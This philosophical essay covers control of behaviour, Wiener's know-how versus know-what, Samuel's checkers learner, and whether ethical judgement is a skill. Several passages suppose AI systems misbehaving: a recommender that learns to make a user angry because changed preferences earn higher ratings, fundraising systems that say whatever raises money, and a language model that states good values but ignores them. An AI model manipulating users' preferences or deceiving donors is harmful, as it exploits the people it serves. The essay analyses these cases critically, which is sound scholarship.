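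This is unfair to many commanders, who study morale, and advertisers study motives even more closely. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, the American psychotherapist Carl Rogers mentioned research on women who said they disliked the taste of instant coffee but at a deeper level associated it with laziness and bad housekeeping. Studies like this one led to sales campaigns aimed at unconscious motives. The women's motives mattered a great deal as causes of what they might buy, but not as reasons for or against influencing them in this way. Jonas's comparison holds if we take it to mean that people's motives are not counted as reasons, and a more detailed model of motives would not answer that objection.

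### Rogers and Skinner

Rogers thought that psychology was about to give this sort of power to anyone who wanted it. Experimenters had persuaded people to report, against the evidence of their senses, that one figure was larger than another by making them believe that everyone else saw it that way. Richard Crutchfield found that a false majority strongly influenced about a third of the answers, though some people hardly ever gave in. Rogers believed that psychologists already knew a good deal about how to produce both people who conform and people who resist. He also suspected that interrogators who broke prisoners were using the principles of psychotherapy in reverse, though he admitted that no objective research had verified this. If he was right, interrogators can destroy a prisoner's confidence using the same knowledge that helps therapists build up a client's.

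On 4 September 1956, Carl Rogers debated the control of human behaviour with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner in Chicago. *Science* published the exchange as "Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior". Skinner explained actions by the rewards and punishments that had followed similar actions in the past, and he wanted to design whole cultures on this basis. Wiener's question about why we wish to control people therefore applied to Skinner too, although he was not a cyberneticist.

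Skinner argued that we control one another all the time. According to Dooley's *Kuhn and Psychology*, Skinner complained that people condemn coercion but approve of persuasion only because persuasion is less conspicuous or less effective, which preserves an illusion of choice. That explanation is doubtful. A teacher who openly proves Pythagoras's theorem may convince every pupil, and nobody objects. A clumsy bribe may convince no one and still be wrong. The proof respects the pupils because they can check each step and would be right to reject it if a step failed. We can recognise this difference and still accept that the teacher caused their belief.

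Rogers asked who would be controlled, who would do the controlling, and above all to what end. He thought history gave little support to the hope that scientists or some other benevolent group would end up in charge. German rocket scientists worked devotedly for Hitler and then for the Americans or the Russians, depending on who captured them. Rogers thought behavioural scientists who cared only about their science would probably also serve whoever held power.

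His main argument was that people must choose an end before a science can help achieve it. Engineers can say which steel will hold up a bridge once somebody has decided to build one. Dooley quotes Rogers's claim that the initial purpose "always and necessarily lies outside the scope" of the research it prompts. In Rogers's example of a school, teachers can learn from science how to instil reading and arithmetic, or how to develop skill in solving problems. Researchers can also compare these two aims, but only by a further standard, such as success at college, which somebody also has to choose.

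Rogers made the separation a little too sharp. Research into how to achieve an aim can give us reason to abandon it, as when surveyors discover that a planned bridge would destroy a village. But the discovery changes their plan only because they already care about the village.

Skinner replied that the survival of a culture would test its methods of control. He bet on the group whose practices produced healthy, happy, secure, productive and creative people. He said he could explain why he wanted mankind to survive only as a physiologist might explain why a person wants to breathe. This explains the desire but doesn't adequately answer Rogers, who wanted to know what would justify acting on it.

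Survival is also a poor test of control. Dubarle had already described a society that would be stable *because* its rulers kept everyone else ignorant. Skinner could answer that such a society would adapt badly and lose to a freer one, as Wiener thought a society modelled on an ant colony would. He may be right, but if the tyranny won, Skinner would have to say that its methods had passed the test, and few people who prefer the free society would change their minds. The result would also come too late to help a government that must choose a policy this year.

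Skinner's stronger point was that refusing to control people is not neutral. A therapist who stops directing a client leaves him to the influence of his family, his employer and advertisers. Rogers had himself described conditions that a therapist can set up and the changes in the client that predictably follow, so he could not claim that good therapists exert no control in Skinner's sense. Someone who leaves things alone may owe a justification as much as someone who intervenes. But even if some control is unavoidable, that doesn't justify any particular controller.

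In *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), Skinner proposed replacing the question "who will exert the control?" with questions about what leads people to control others, and under what conditions they behave like tyrants or like people of goodwill. The answers might help someone drafting a constitution decide to limit terms of office or separate the police from the courts. But the drafter would use them this way only if they already thought tyranny was worth preventing.

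Dooley concludes that the two men talked past each other, because Skinner's basic commitment was to science as seen by an outside observer and Rogers's was to the experience of the person acting. This explains their quarrel over free will well. Rogers pointed to clients who made their own choices, and Skinner answered that the causes must lie elsewhere in the clients' surroundings. The argument about ends doesn't depend on that quarrel. Even if Skinner was right that every choice has a cause, a headmistress still has to decide what her school is for, and a complete list of the causes acting on her would not tell her what to decide.

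### Counting the observer

Mead and von Foerster founded a movement that tried to include the controller in the system being studied. Its members called it second-order cybernetics, to distinguish it from first-order cybernetics, which leaves the observer out. In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, Glanville applies this idea to a thermostat. The switch on the wall turns the boiler on and off, but the heat from the boiler also turns the switch on and off. He concludes that they share control and that neither is the controller, although we usually say that the switch controls the boiler. This usefully corrects the commander's view, because a teacher who changes how her pupils behave will often find that they have changed how she teaches.

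But two parties can influence each other without having equal power. A prisoner's conduct affects what his guard does, yet only the guard has the keys. Even in Glanville's example, where the switch and the boiler respond to each other, neither set the target temperature.

Glanville reaches the stranger conclusion that an observer inside a system cannot see any purpose it has. An observer on the shore sees a ship keep turning towards a port and connects the two by ascribing a goal. Glanville argues that an observer inside the system does not stand apart from ship and port in this way. Some purposes may be hidden from those inside. The owners may have insured the ship heavily and hope, without telling the crew, that it sinks. But the captain is also inside the system, and he knows that he is heading for Lisbon. If nobody inside a system could see its purpose, officials in Dubarle's government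 could honestly say that they did not know what their policy was for.

Von Foerster drew almost the opposite lesson in 1979. In first-order cybernetics, he wrote, the observer enters the system by stipulating the system's purpose, and in second-order cybernetics by stipulating his own purpose. He warned that otherwise people would have an excuse for passing responsibility for their actions to somebody else by saying they were only obeying orders. This improves on the theory of 1943 because a minister who used Dubarle's machine would have to include himself in the description, along with his target for public opinion and what he hoped to gain from it.

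A ruler could stipulate his own purpose, as von Foerster asked, and still be a tyrant. He could announce, for example, that he wants to remain in office for life. Von Foerster's requirement identifies who must give a justification, which is useful when an official blames a machine for his decisions, but it doesn't show whether the justification is any good.

Von Foerster proposed that one should always act to increase the number of choices, a principle that could help to judge control. It rightly condemns a ruler who keeps his people ignorant. It is less convincing when it favours opening a second casino in a compulsive gambler's street. And a landlord's freedom to evict may reduce his tenants' freedom to stay, so someone has to decide whose choices matter more. Above all, the principle doesn't follow from the circularity of feedback. Someone who valued order more than choice could accept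 everything in second-order cybernetics and still reject the principle.

### Changing what people want

Companies now train machine learning systems on how people respond to them, and these systems can change the preferences they are supposed to serve. Micah Carroll and colleagues examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Engineers usually represent a user's preferences with a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and train the system as if those preferences were fixed. But what people watch and read can change what they like, and if the changed users give higher scores, training will favour whatever changed them.

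Suppose a service shows a woman one film a week for ten weeks. At first she would give a film about gardening 5 points and an angry political film 1 point. After two political films she comes to enjoy them and gives each later one 9 points. Ten gardening films earn 50 points, while ten political films earn 2 × 1 + 8 × 9 = 74. A system trained to maximise the ratings she gives at the time will learn to make her angry, even if nobody at the company wanted that. If the company instead scores every film by her original tastes, the political films earn only 10 points, and the same learning method will train the system to show her gardening films.

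Scoring by original tastes may seem safer, but it can prevent good changes. The woman's numbers could also describe a boy who starts out preferring cartoons to piano practice and comes to love the piano after two weeks at the keyboard. A tutoring system that scores everything by his original tastes will leave him with the cartoons. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, we can't use them to tell an education from a corruption. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences can change. Each either gave the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to influence them in good ones. Their result doesn't rule out a better definition, but whoever chooses one will be judging which changes in a person are for the better.

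When a system learns to ask people for money, donations are no better a guide than ratings, because a donation does not show whether the donor had good reason to give or was glad of it a month later.

A charity that buys mosquito nets could train a fundraising system on the money the system brings in, and so could a swindler who has invented a charity. Both systems would learn from the same kind of record, and the purpose of the money would depend on who owned the account. Penalising false statements during training would make the swindler worse off, since he cannot describe his charity truthfully and still collect, but he decides what the training penalises.

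## What does a learning machine learn?

The charity's fundraising system and the swindler's would both get better at raising money, but neither would learn whether the money was going to a good cause. In Wiener's terms, they would gain "know-how" but lack "know-what". In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he complained that American newspapers had boasted of the nation's know-how ever since the atomic bomb. He thought the country had much less know-what, which he considered more important and by which we determine "what our purposes are to be".

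Wiener's example was a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, a piano that plays itself. After a week or two it became clear that he had no particular interest in the music. He was fascinated by the mechanism and by its inventor's skill in overcoming the difficulties. Wiener thought this attitude admirable in a high-school student, but left readers to decide how admirable it was in someone on whom a country's cultural future depended.

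The engineer does have a purpose, which is to enjoy clever machinery for its own sake, and that is harmless. The worry is that when he decides what to build for other people, he may judge a bomb the way he judges the piano, by how cleverly it works.

The passage is about American engineers, not machines. The claim that a learning machine has know-how without know-what goes further, and Wiener prepared for it over the next few pages with two stories about magic.

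### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father acquires a dried paw that grants wishes and asks it for two hundred pounds (a hundred in Wiener's 1954 retelling). A man from the factory where his son works then brings him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death at work. In the other story, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and frees an angry djinnee that has resolved to kill whoever lets it out.

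In 1954 Wiener matched each story to a type of machine. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw, "completely literal-minded". A machine that learns is like the djinnee, because it need not make the decisions we would have made, or even decisions we could accept. Ten years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. A machine set to win will ignore everything except victory according to the rules. In a war game it might win by exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of winning.

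The two comparisons are compatible because a learning machine's methods may surprise its builders, as the djinnee surprised the fisherman, while its aim remains exactly what they specified, just as the paw granted exactly what was wished for.

Wiener (1960) gave a more everyday case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

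A glassblower working by hand would probably have stopped when the shelves were full. Wiener noted in 1964 that we usually pursue a wish in stages and compare each stage with what we expected, so we can turn back before it is too late. The father in the story would have turned back at once if he had seen the harm his wish would cause. When a machine makes the comparison for us, it compares only what its builders set it to measure.

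### How Samuel's program learned

Wiener's main example of a learning machine was a program that played checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described how he had written it for an IBM computer. He chose checkers because it has definite rules and a definite goal, but no known procedure that guarantees reaching it. He estimated that exploring every path through a game would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three billion moves per second.

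The program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and gives a score to each position it could reach. The score is a sum of features of the board, each multiplied by a weight:

score = piece advantage term + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

One feature might be how many more moves the machine has than its opponent, and another might be how strongly it controls the centre. The program picks the move that would lead to the best score if the opponent made the replies that lower the score most.

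It learns by changing the weights. The program keeps the score it gave to a position, and after the next exchange of moves it calculates a new score by looking ahead again. If the new score is higher, the position was better than it had seemed, so the program should give more weight to features that counted in its favour and less to features that counted against it. If the new score is lower, it should do the opposite. Samuel's program made these changes indirectly, using a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution had matched the sign of the error. It could also change which 16 features it used from a list of 38, and it moved a feature to the bottom of the reserve list if that feature repeatedly had the weakest connection with the errors.

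This is feedback applied to the program's own way of judging positions, and like other feedback systems, it could become unstable. In early experiments, Samuel compared scores calculated before and after a change of weights, and the program began to oscillate. He likened this to the instability that a long delay causes in the feedback loop of an electrical circuit.

The program practised against a second version of itself, whose weights stayed the same throughout each game. It played extremely badly in the first seven of 28 games. By the last seven, people were calling it "a better-than-average player". But Samuel judged the learning erratic, and at least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point. After he made the learning more stable, the learning version won 18 of the first 28 games in a new series, lost four and drew six.

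Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. According to Wiener, Samuel lost to his program fairly consistently for a while, until further instruction and practice put him ahead again. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much stronger program that still couldn't outplay the masters.

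### Learning to lose

The program could not alter the piece advantage term, which compares each side's men and kings, counting a king as one and a half men. Samuel insisted that the experimenter fix the sign of this term, because it is in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

A player wins by leaving the opponent with no legal move, not by having more pieces. The program tested for a win separately from piece advantage, but a win comes only at the end of the game, usually too many moves ahead for the program to detect. Until then, piece advantage indicates whether play is moving toward a win.

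Samuel gives another reason for the fixed term in a footnote. The learning procedure is designed to make earlier scores agree with later ones. If the program could use any features at all, it might achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes, but it would learn nothing about checkers. Keeping piece advantage in the score prevents this. Consistency alone is too weak a standard for a checkers program, just as it was too weak to condemn the swindler whose values fitted together.

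Samuel also wrote that the program needed "a sense of direction", which was separate from the sign of the piece advantage term. This was for a version that learned by rote, storing positions with their scores. A player with two kings against one can win from almost any position, so this version rated every move equally good and could waste time indefinitely. Samuel therefore built in another preference, for quicker wins, by making a score count for slightly less the further ahead it lay.

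Samuel observed that if someone reverses the sign of piece advantage, the program plays "give-away" checkers, in which each player tries to lose pieces. Learning can then only make it better at giving them away.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that an extra man is worth 8 points and that the machine scores only two other features, mobility and control of the centre, each with a weight of 2. The sides have equal pieces, and the machine is 3 ahead on mobility and 2 behind in the centre, so the position scores 2 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. The rules then force the machine to capture a man, and nothing else changes, so the score rises to 8 + 2 = 10. The earlier position was better than its score suggested, so mobility, which had counted in its favour, should gain weight, and control of the centre should lose some.

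Now suppose an extra man is worth −8. The same position again scores 2, but the same capture takes the score to −8 + 2 = −6. The earlier position was worse than it seemed, so mobility should lose weight and control of the centre should gain some. After many games, one machine may be very hard to beat at checkers and the other at give-away. Both learned by the same procedure, but nothing they learned helps determine which game is the right one to play.

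Samuel replied to Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. He also argued that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Wiener had denied this, partly because checkers programs used tactics their programmers had not foreseen.

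They were both partly right. Samuel's program produced moves he had not thought of, but its aim was his, as the game of give-away shows. This should not reassure anyone worried about the monkey's paw, because the bottle factory also carried out the intention its owner had put into it.

### Preferences, constraints and levels of policy

Wiener had already explained in 1954 why a learning machine needs something that does not learn. He distinguished between a preference, which makes one sort of behaviour more likely but leaves others possible, and a constraint, which fixes some feature of the behaviour permanently. He warned that a chess machine built without the rules as constraints "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely. A machine with the rules built in can still learn tactics and policies. In Samuel's program, the legal moves and the piece advantage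 term are constraints, and the adjustable weights express preferences.

Human ends don't fit neatly into either class. A banker who retrains as a nurse has changed her aim, which a constraint would have prevented. But if she retrained because she came to think nursing mattered more, her aim did not merely drift. A programmer who makes an aim a constraint stops it from drifting, but also prevents it from being corrected if it was wrong.

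Machines can learn at more than one level, as Wiener explained in 1960. A chess player has to think about tactics, then strategy, then the general considerations that should determine the strategy. She also has to judge how far back her record of past games is still a good guide, because old games become less relevant as chess theory develops. Each level requires her to study a longer stretch of the past than the one below it.

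Wiener likened these levels to Bertrand Russell's logical types, which separate classes of things from classes of classes, and so on upwards. Mixing the types leads to puzzles such as the barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves, and who therefore shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. Wiener concluded that looking for the best policy at all levels at once is equally futile. He saw no definite limit to the level that machines might reach, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

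All the levels he described are about how to win. A machine might learn that a fashionable opening had become weak and that an older one would now catch opponents unprepared. This would be very sophisticated know-how, but adding more levels of the same kind would not lead the machine to consider whether the game was worth winning.

### The objection in premises

The charge that a learning machine has know-how only can now be stated as an argument:

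1. A learning machine learns by improving its performance according to a criterion.
2. The criterion is not itself a product of that learning.
3. Know-what requires the ability to judge whether a criterion is worth meeting.
4. Therefore a machine that learns in this way gains know-how but no know-what.

The first premise is close to Wiener's definition of learning in *God and Golem, Inc*. He said that a system learns when it changes how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones to do better by some criterion of merit. Without a criterion, there would be no successful policy to learn. He compared this situation to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where winning has no meaning because the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules.

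This is too narrow as a definition of all learning. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, the rats soon ran the maze as well as others that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the layout before there was anything to succeed at. But the premise is about machines like Samuel's, and it is true of them.

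A machine can also learn criteria, but the second premise still holds for whichever criterion comes last. Samuel remarked that a programmer who did not know the right sign for piece advantage could find it by testing. A machine could run the tests itself, playing half its games with each sign and keeping the one that won more often. It would then have learned the criterion that guides its weights, but only by using a further criterion, winning. Engineers can also have a machine infer its reward function from what people do, but they have to supply the rule for inferring it. In both cases, as in the regress of set points, learning one criterion requires another.

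The premise is just as true of people. Wiener called natural selection a kind of learning by the race rather than by the individual. Natural selection may have produced a baby's dislike of pain, but the baby didn't learn it.

Adults don't seem to choose their final ends from nothing either. Harry Frankfurt argued in later work that people can't simply decide what to love, and few parents decided to love their children. Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that nobody can be ultimately responsible for the way they are. A person would already need some principles of choice to choose her own character for reasons, and she would have had to choose those principles too. No one would have know-what if it required an end with no outside source at all.

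The third premise must therefore make the more modest claim that a person can judge some of her ends in the light of others, and of what she finds out, without having chosen them all. Wiener wrote that we use know-what to determine "not only how to accomplish our purposes" but also what they should be, which suggests that this judgement includes questions about means. Considering means and ends together makes sense, because we can hardly tell whether a purpose is worth having until we know what we would have to give up for it.

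On this reading, the conclusion follows from the premises only if nothing a machine learns under a criterion can help it judge that criterion, and that is not true of people, at least. A student might go into medicine for the salary and learn whatever will get her promoted. That work puts her among sick people for years, and she discovers that relieving their pain matters more to her than the money, which gives her a reason to pursue a different aim.

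Samuel's program could not do the same. It could represent only positions, moves and scores, so it could never find a reason to stop playing checkers. The problem is that it had nothing to weigh its aim against, not that the aim came from outside, since the student's ambition may have come from her parents.

A language model is much less limited in this respect. It is a program trained on an enormous quantity of human writing to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. To predict sermons, obituaries and letters of advice, it has to pick up patterns in what people say is worth doing or having. It therefore learns statements about purposes as well as the rules of grammar and chess openings, including statements that accurate prediction is a poor purpose in life.

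The training criterion rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right. A swindler's sales letter is as useful for this purpose as a sermon against fraud. The same is true of a horoscope and an astronomy textbook, yet a model trained on both may still answer questions about the planets correctly. So the fact that the criterion doesn't reward being right can't show by itself that a model has learned nothing about astronomy or about what is worth doing.

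The objector could better reply that being able to state an end is different from being guided by it. The doctor's discovery changed what she did, but a model might write an excellent paragraph on why honesty matters more than profit and then, when told to raise money, say whatever raises the most. It would then have learned the materials for know-what without using them to judge its own task. We can't tell from the four premises whether a particular system does this, because they cover only how the system learned.

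### A different distinction

Philosophers had begun to argue about a similar-sounding pair of terms a few years before Wiener wrote about know-what. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is the case. A boy may recite every rule and maxim of chess and still play badly, while a good player may be unable to say what she is doing right. Ryle also argued that skill can't consist in consulting facts before acting. People can consult facts intelligently or stupidly, so consulting them would also take skill, and that skill would require consulting further facts, without end.

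Ryle separated abilities from knowledge of facts, whereas Wiener separated means from ends. Knowing a fact from a chess manual, such as that doubled pawns are usually a weakness, would count as knowing *that* for Ryle, but for Wiener it is know-how because it is about how to win.

In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She has to grasp this practically, as a rider does, and not merely by watching someone else and thinking "that is how". If they are right, and if either program knows anything at all, Samuel's program knows of some way of playing that it is a way to win, and the give-away program knows of another that it is a way to lose all its pieces. Neither fact is about whether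 to win or lose, so Wiener's question is still open, as it is if Ryle is right and the two programs have only abilities.

The dispute does undermine a careless version of the objection, in which machines can't have know-what because they acquire only skills and know-what is knowledge of facts. If Stanley and Williamson are right, having a skill already involves knowing facts. The objection would also fail if know-what were itself a skill.

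## Is knowing what is good itself a skill?

A long tradition in ethics holds that people learn what is worth doing much as they learn a craft, by practising with someone who already does it well. Aristotle compared becoming a just person to becoming a builder. If that view is right, Wiener drew the line between know-how and know-what too sharply, because some of our knowledge of what to aim at would be know-how.

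### Why a rule book is not enough

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) asked what a kind person knows. She behaves kindly when a situation calls for it, simply because it calls for it. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her action wouldn't show kindness. She must therefore be able to detect what situations require of her. McDowell called this ability a reliable sensitivity, "a sort of perceptual capacity", and argued that her virtue consists in it.

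This sensitivity has to include more than concern for people's feelings. Suppose a manager could spare an employee's feelings by giving him the credit for a colleague's work. A kind manager will see that the colleague has a right to the credit and that this matters more here. McDowell concluded that nobody can fully possess kindness without fairness, or any virtue without the rest. On his view, the names of the virtues refer to different ways of exercising a single sensitivity.

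McDowell agreed with Aristotle that we can't write down what such a person knows as a set of principles, and then deduce what she should do from the principles and the facts. However carefully we drew up the code, cases would arise in which applying it mechanically struck us as wrong, even though we hadn't changed our minds about anything. "Keep your promises" gives the wrong answer when keeping a lunch appointment means walking past a road accident. We can add an exception for emergencies, but to apply it we still have to recognise an emergency.

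McDowell argued that people can judge consistently from one case to the next without a formula, using an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Any finite run of correct answers is compatible with a later departure like this, so even in arithmetic we rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell saw no reason to call ethics irrational for relying on it too.

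The argument shows that moral judgement can be rational without a formula, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. In 1930 W. D. Ross proposed that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count, though others may outweigh them. A code listing such considerations would capture part of what the kind person knows. But we couldn't learn from it how much each consideration counts in a particular situation, which is usually what we want to know when we ask a wise friend for advice.

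### From novice to expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people might come to know what no rule book contains. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) distinguished five stages in learning a skill, such as driving:

1. A novice follows rules that she can apply without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
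2. An advanced beginner also responds to things that she can learn only from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A competent driver faces too many details to consider them all, so she adopts a plan and attends to what bears on it. She feels relieved if it works and shaken if the car skids.
4. A proficient driver senses at once that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or merely ease off.
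5. An expert's foot simply lifts off the accelerator.

The brothers used chess to test the last stage. An international master, Julio Kaplan, had to add up numbers that arrived at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests he wasn't relying much on conscious calculation, but the test involved only one player, and he may have played below his usual strength and still done well because his opponent was weaker.

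Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought ethical learning would follow the same path. A child who has learned never to lie might tell a murderer where her friend is hiding. Her guilt over the friend's death teaches her to make an exception when the truth would seriously hurt someone. This new rule will sometimes fail too, and with enough experience she may come to lie or tell the truth as the situation demands, without consulting a rule. The brothers therefore rejected the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which put reasoning from universal principles at the top. By their account, someone who steps back from a familiar situation to apply a principle is acting like a merely competent driver. Experts deliberate mostly by questioning their intuitions and talking to people who see the matter differently. They need principles only when a situation is so strange that they have no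 intuition about it.

The comparison with driving is weakest over what counts as success. A driver succeeds by getting round the bend without skidding, but in ethics, Dreyfus and Dreyfus admitted, success seems to mean doing what accepted ethical experts do and approve of. They called this circular, though not viciously so. But a boy who grew up in a slave-owning family could have learned from the most respected people in his county to give orders to slaves with ease. The brothers accepted that criticizing a community's ethics requires an independent source of justification, which their model doesn't provide. It explains how someone masters the ethics of her community, whether or not those ethics are good.

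The model also relies on the learner's feelings. Dreyfus and Dreyfus remarked that a driver who enjoyed skidding would never become an acceptable member of the driving community, though he might make an excellent stunt driver. Similarly, the child revises her rule about lying because she grieves for her friend, and she would not have learned the same lesson if she had felt nothing.

Francisco Varela, the biologist who helped develop autopoiesis, took up the idea in lectures at Bologna. In *Ethical Know-How*, he treated ethics first as everyday readiness to act and only secondarily as judging by rules. He drew on Buddhist thought and the Confucian philosopher Mencius. Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, notes that the lectures also owe much to Hubert Dreyfus.

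In one story, Mencius talks to a king who spared an ox from sacrifice because he couldn't bear its frightened look. Mencius urged him to extend the same kindness to his people. Extending a feeling takes skill, since the king has to see how a hungry village resembles a frightened ox. But he could extend his compassion only because he already felt some, and Mencius believed that people are born with the beginnings of it.

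Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, gives reasons a larger role. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she argues that virtues resemble skills in requiring both a "need to learn" and a "drive to aspire". A piano pupil who copies her teacher's every gesture can't yet play. She has to understand why he plays as he does and then tackle pieces he never taught her. *Practical Expertise* (Annas, 2012) argues that people develop and exercise expertise differently from routine, though expertise can look like routine because it is direct and effortless.

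Annas also expects experts to be able to explain what they do, which the reviewer of *Intelligent Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought was rather demanding. As van Grunsven explains, Hubert Dreyfus denied that ethical expertise can be articulated in concepts, and so disagreed even with McDowell. *Knowing more than we can tell* looks for a position between Annas and Dreyfus, in which skilled perception involves a conceptual understanding broader than anything the expert can state. This seems true of many kind people, who may say only that someone "looked lonely" and yet know well what they are responding to.

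### The doctor and the poisoner

Plato saw a problem with treating goodness as a skill. In the *Republic*, Socrates observes that whoever is best at protecting people from a disease is also best at giving it to them unnoticed. A modern doctor who knows the safe dose of a drug also knows the fatal one. Socrates adds that if justice were a skill at guarding money, the just man would also be a skilled thief. Plato intends this absurd conclusion to show that something is wrong with this account of justice.

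Practical wisdom is the capacity to see what is worth doing in a particular situation and to act on it. Aristotle distinguished it from skill by noting that a deliberate error is better than an accidental one in matters of skill, but worse in matters of practical wisdom or virtue. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose, perhaps to show a pupil how it sounds, is a better pianist than one who plays it by mistake. But a man who humiliates his brother on purpose is not kinder or wiser than one who does so by a clumsy remark.

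Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the means to any end. He thought cleverness praiseworthy when the end is noble and villainous when the end is bad. Practically wise people need cleverness too, since good intentions alone don't achieve good ends. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, takes an example from Rosalind Hursthouse in which a well-meaning man jumps straight into a fast river after a child and can't catch up. A wiser rescuer first runs along the bank to get ahead of the child, using knowledge of currents that a kidnapper could also use.

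Philippa Foot restated Aristotle's point in "Virtues and Vices" (1978). A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to illustrate a common mistake can defend her spelling by saying she did it deliberately, but someone who tells a lie can't defend his honesty that way. Foot concluded that a skill is a mere capacity, which its owner may leave unused, whereas a virtue has to engage the will. A retired surgeon may still be a fine surgeon, but a person who gives up acting honestly is dishonest.

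Stichter defends the comparison by considering how we judge performers rather than performances. A surgeon who recommends needless operations for the fees may operate brilliantly, but we would call her a bad doctor. We also criticise a skilled tennis player who doesn't try. Stichter adds that expertise requires motivation. By one common estimate, becoming an expert takes about 10,000 hours of practice aimed at specific weaknesses, and experts have to keep practising to stay good.

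This brings skill closer to virtue, but commitment to a practice is still different from judging whether the practice is worth pursuing. In Stichter's example, a torturer might practise diligently and respond to every demand of his craft, but if he had practical wisdom he would see that he should give it up. Similarly, a tennis player who stops on her way to a match to help the victims of a road accident has judged well, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. Stichter concludes that virtues are moral skills that also need practical wisdom, to judge how the ends of a practice fit into a good life. Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, points out that although Annas holds only that virtue is like a skill and Stichter holds that it is one, neither counts practical wisdom as a skill.

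That is a large concession, since practical wisdom is the part of virtue closest to know-what, and some philosophers refuse to make it. Jason Swartwood argued in 2013 that practical wisdom is the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in fields such as firefighting. Much of a fire captain's expertise is seeing what matters, such as that a floor is about to give way. But she and her crew already agree that they want everybody out alive, whereas people wondering how to live often haven't settled what they want, either with others or in their own minds.

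### Understanding why

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills described more exactly where skill enters into moral knowledge. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, she imagined a woman who learns from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong. The woman may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why consists of several abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. She can also do all this in similar but not identical cases, whereas the woman who relied on her friend might have no idea whether eating eggs is wrong too.

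These abilities lie somewhere between following a rule and reacting by reflex. A child can recite "never lie" without being able to tell when the reason behind it no longer applies. A man who flinches from lying may be just as unable to say what is wrong with it. On Hills's account, understanding is a set of abilities, so part of know-what is a kind of know-how, though it involves working with reasons rather than riding a bicycle or playing the piano. Like other abilities, it improves with practice. But Hills holds that a virtuous person needs the right motives as well as understanding.

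### A question from a dying friend

Suppose Ruth has about two weeks to live. She asks her old friend Daniel whether her son, whom she hasn't seen for years, is coming to visit. Daniel has called the son, who refused to come. To answer her well, Daniel needs perception, technique, reasons and concern.

Daniel uses perception to work out what Ruth is asking. She may want reassurance or the truth about her condition. That morning she asked for paper and a stamp, which suggests that she is thinking of writing to her son while she still can. A nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying patients might hear this in the question at once. The Dreyfus stages explain how a nurse learns to do that better than they explain how anyone learns what a dying person is owed. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that intuition becomes trustworthy only where the environment is regular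 enough and people can learn from the results. Ruth's reaction is a poor guide to whether Daniel chose well, because she may weep at a truth he was right to tell her or smile at a lie.

Technique is the part the skill model explains most easily. Daniel should sit down, say it in one plain sentence, then stop talking and stay with her. Medical students practise such conversations with actors, and most improve.

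Daniel also needs to understand the reasons for telling Ruth. She has little time left, and she can decide whether to write only if she knows. If she were so confused that she would forget the news and grieve again every time he told her, that reason would no longer apply. Practice in thinking through cases can make Daniel better at seeing this. But the skill model takes for granted that Ruth's wishes give him a reason in the first place.

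It also assumes that he cares about her. Dreyfus and Dreyfus assumed that the learner regrets the right things. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, notes that Annas's learner has to want the virtue she is learning. Practice can produce concern, as it did for the student who went into medicine for the salary and came to care about her patients. But another student on the same wards may grow callous as his technique improves, so acquiring the skill doesn't guarantee concern.

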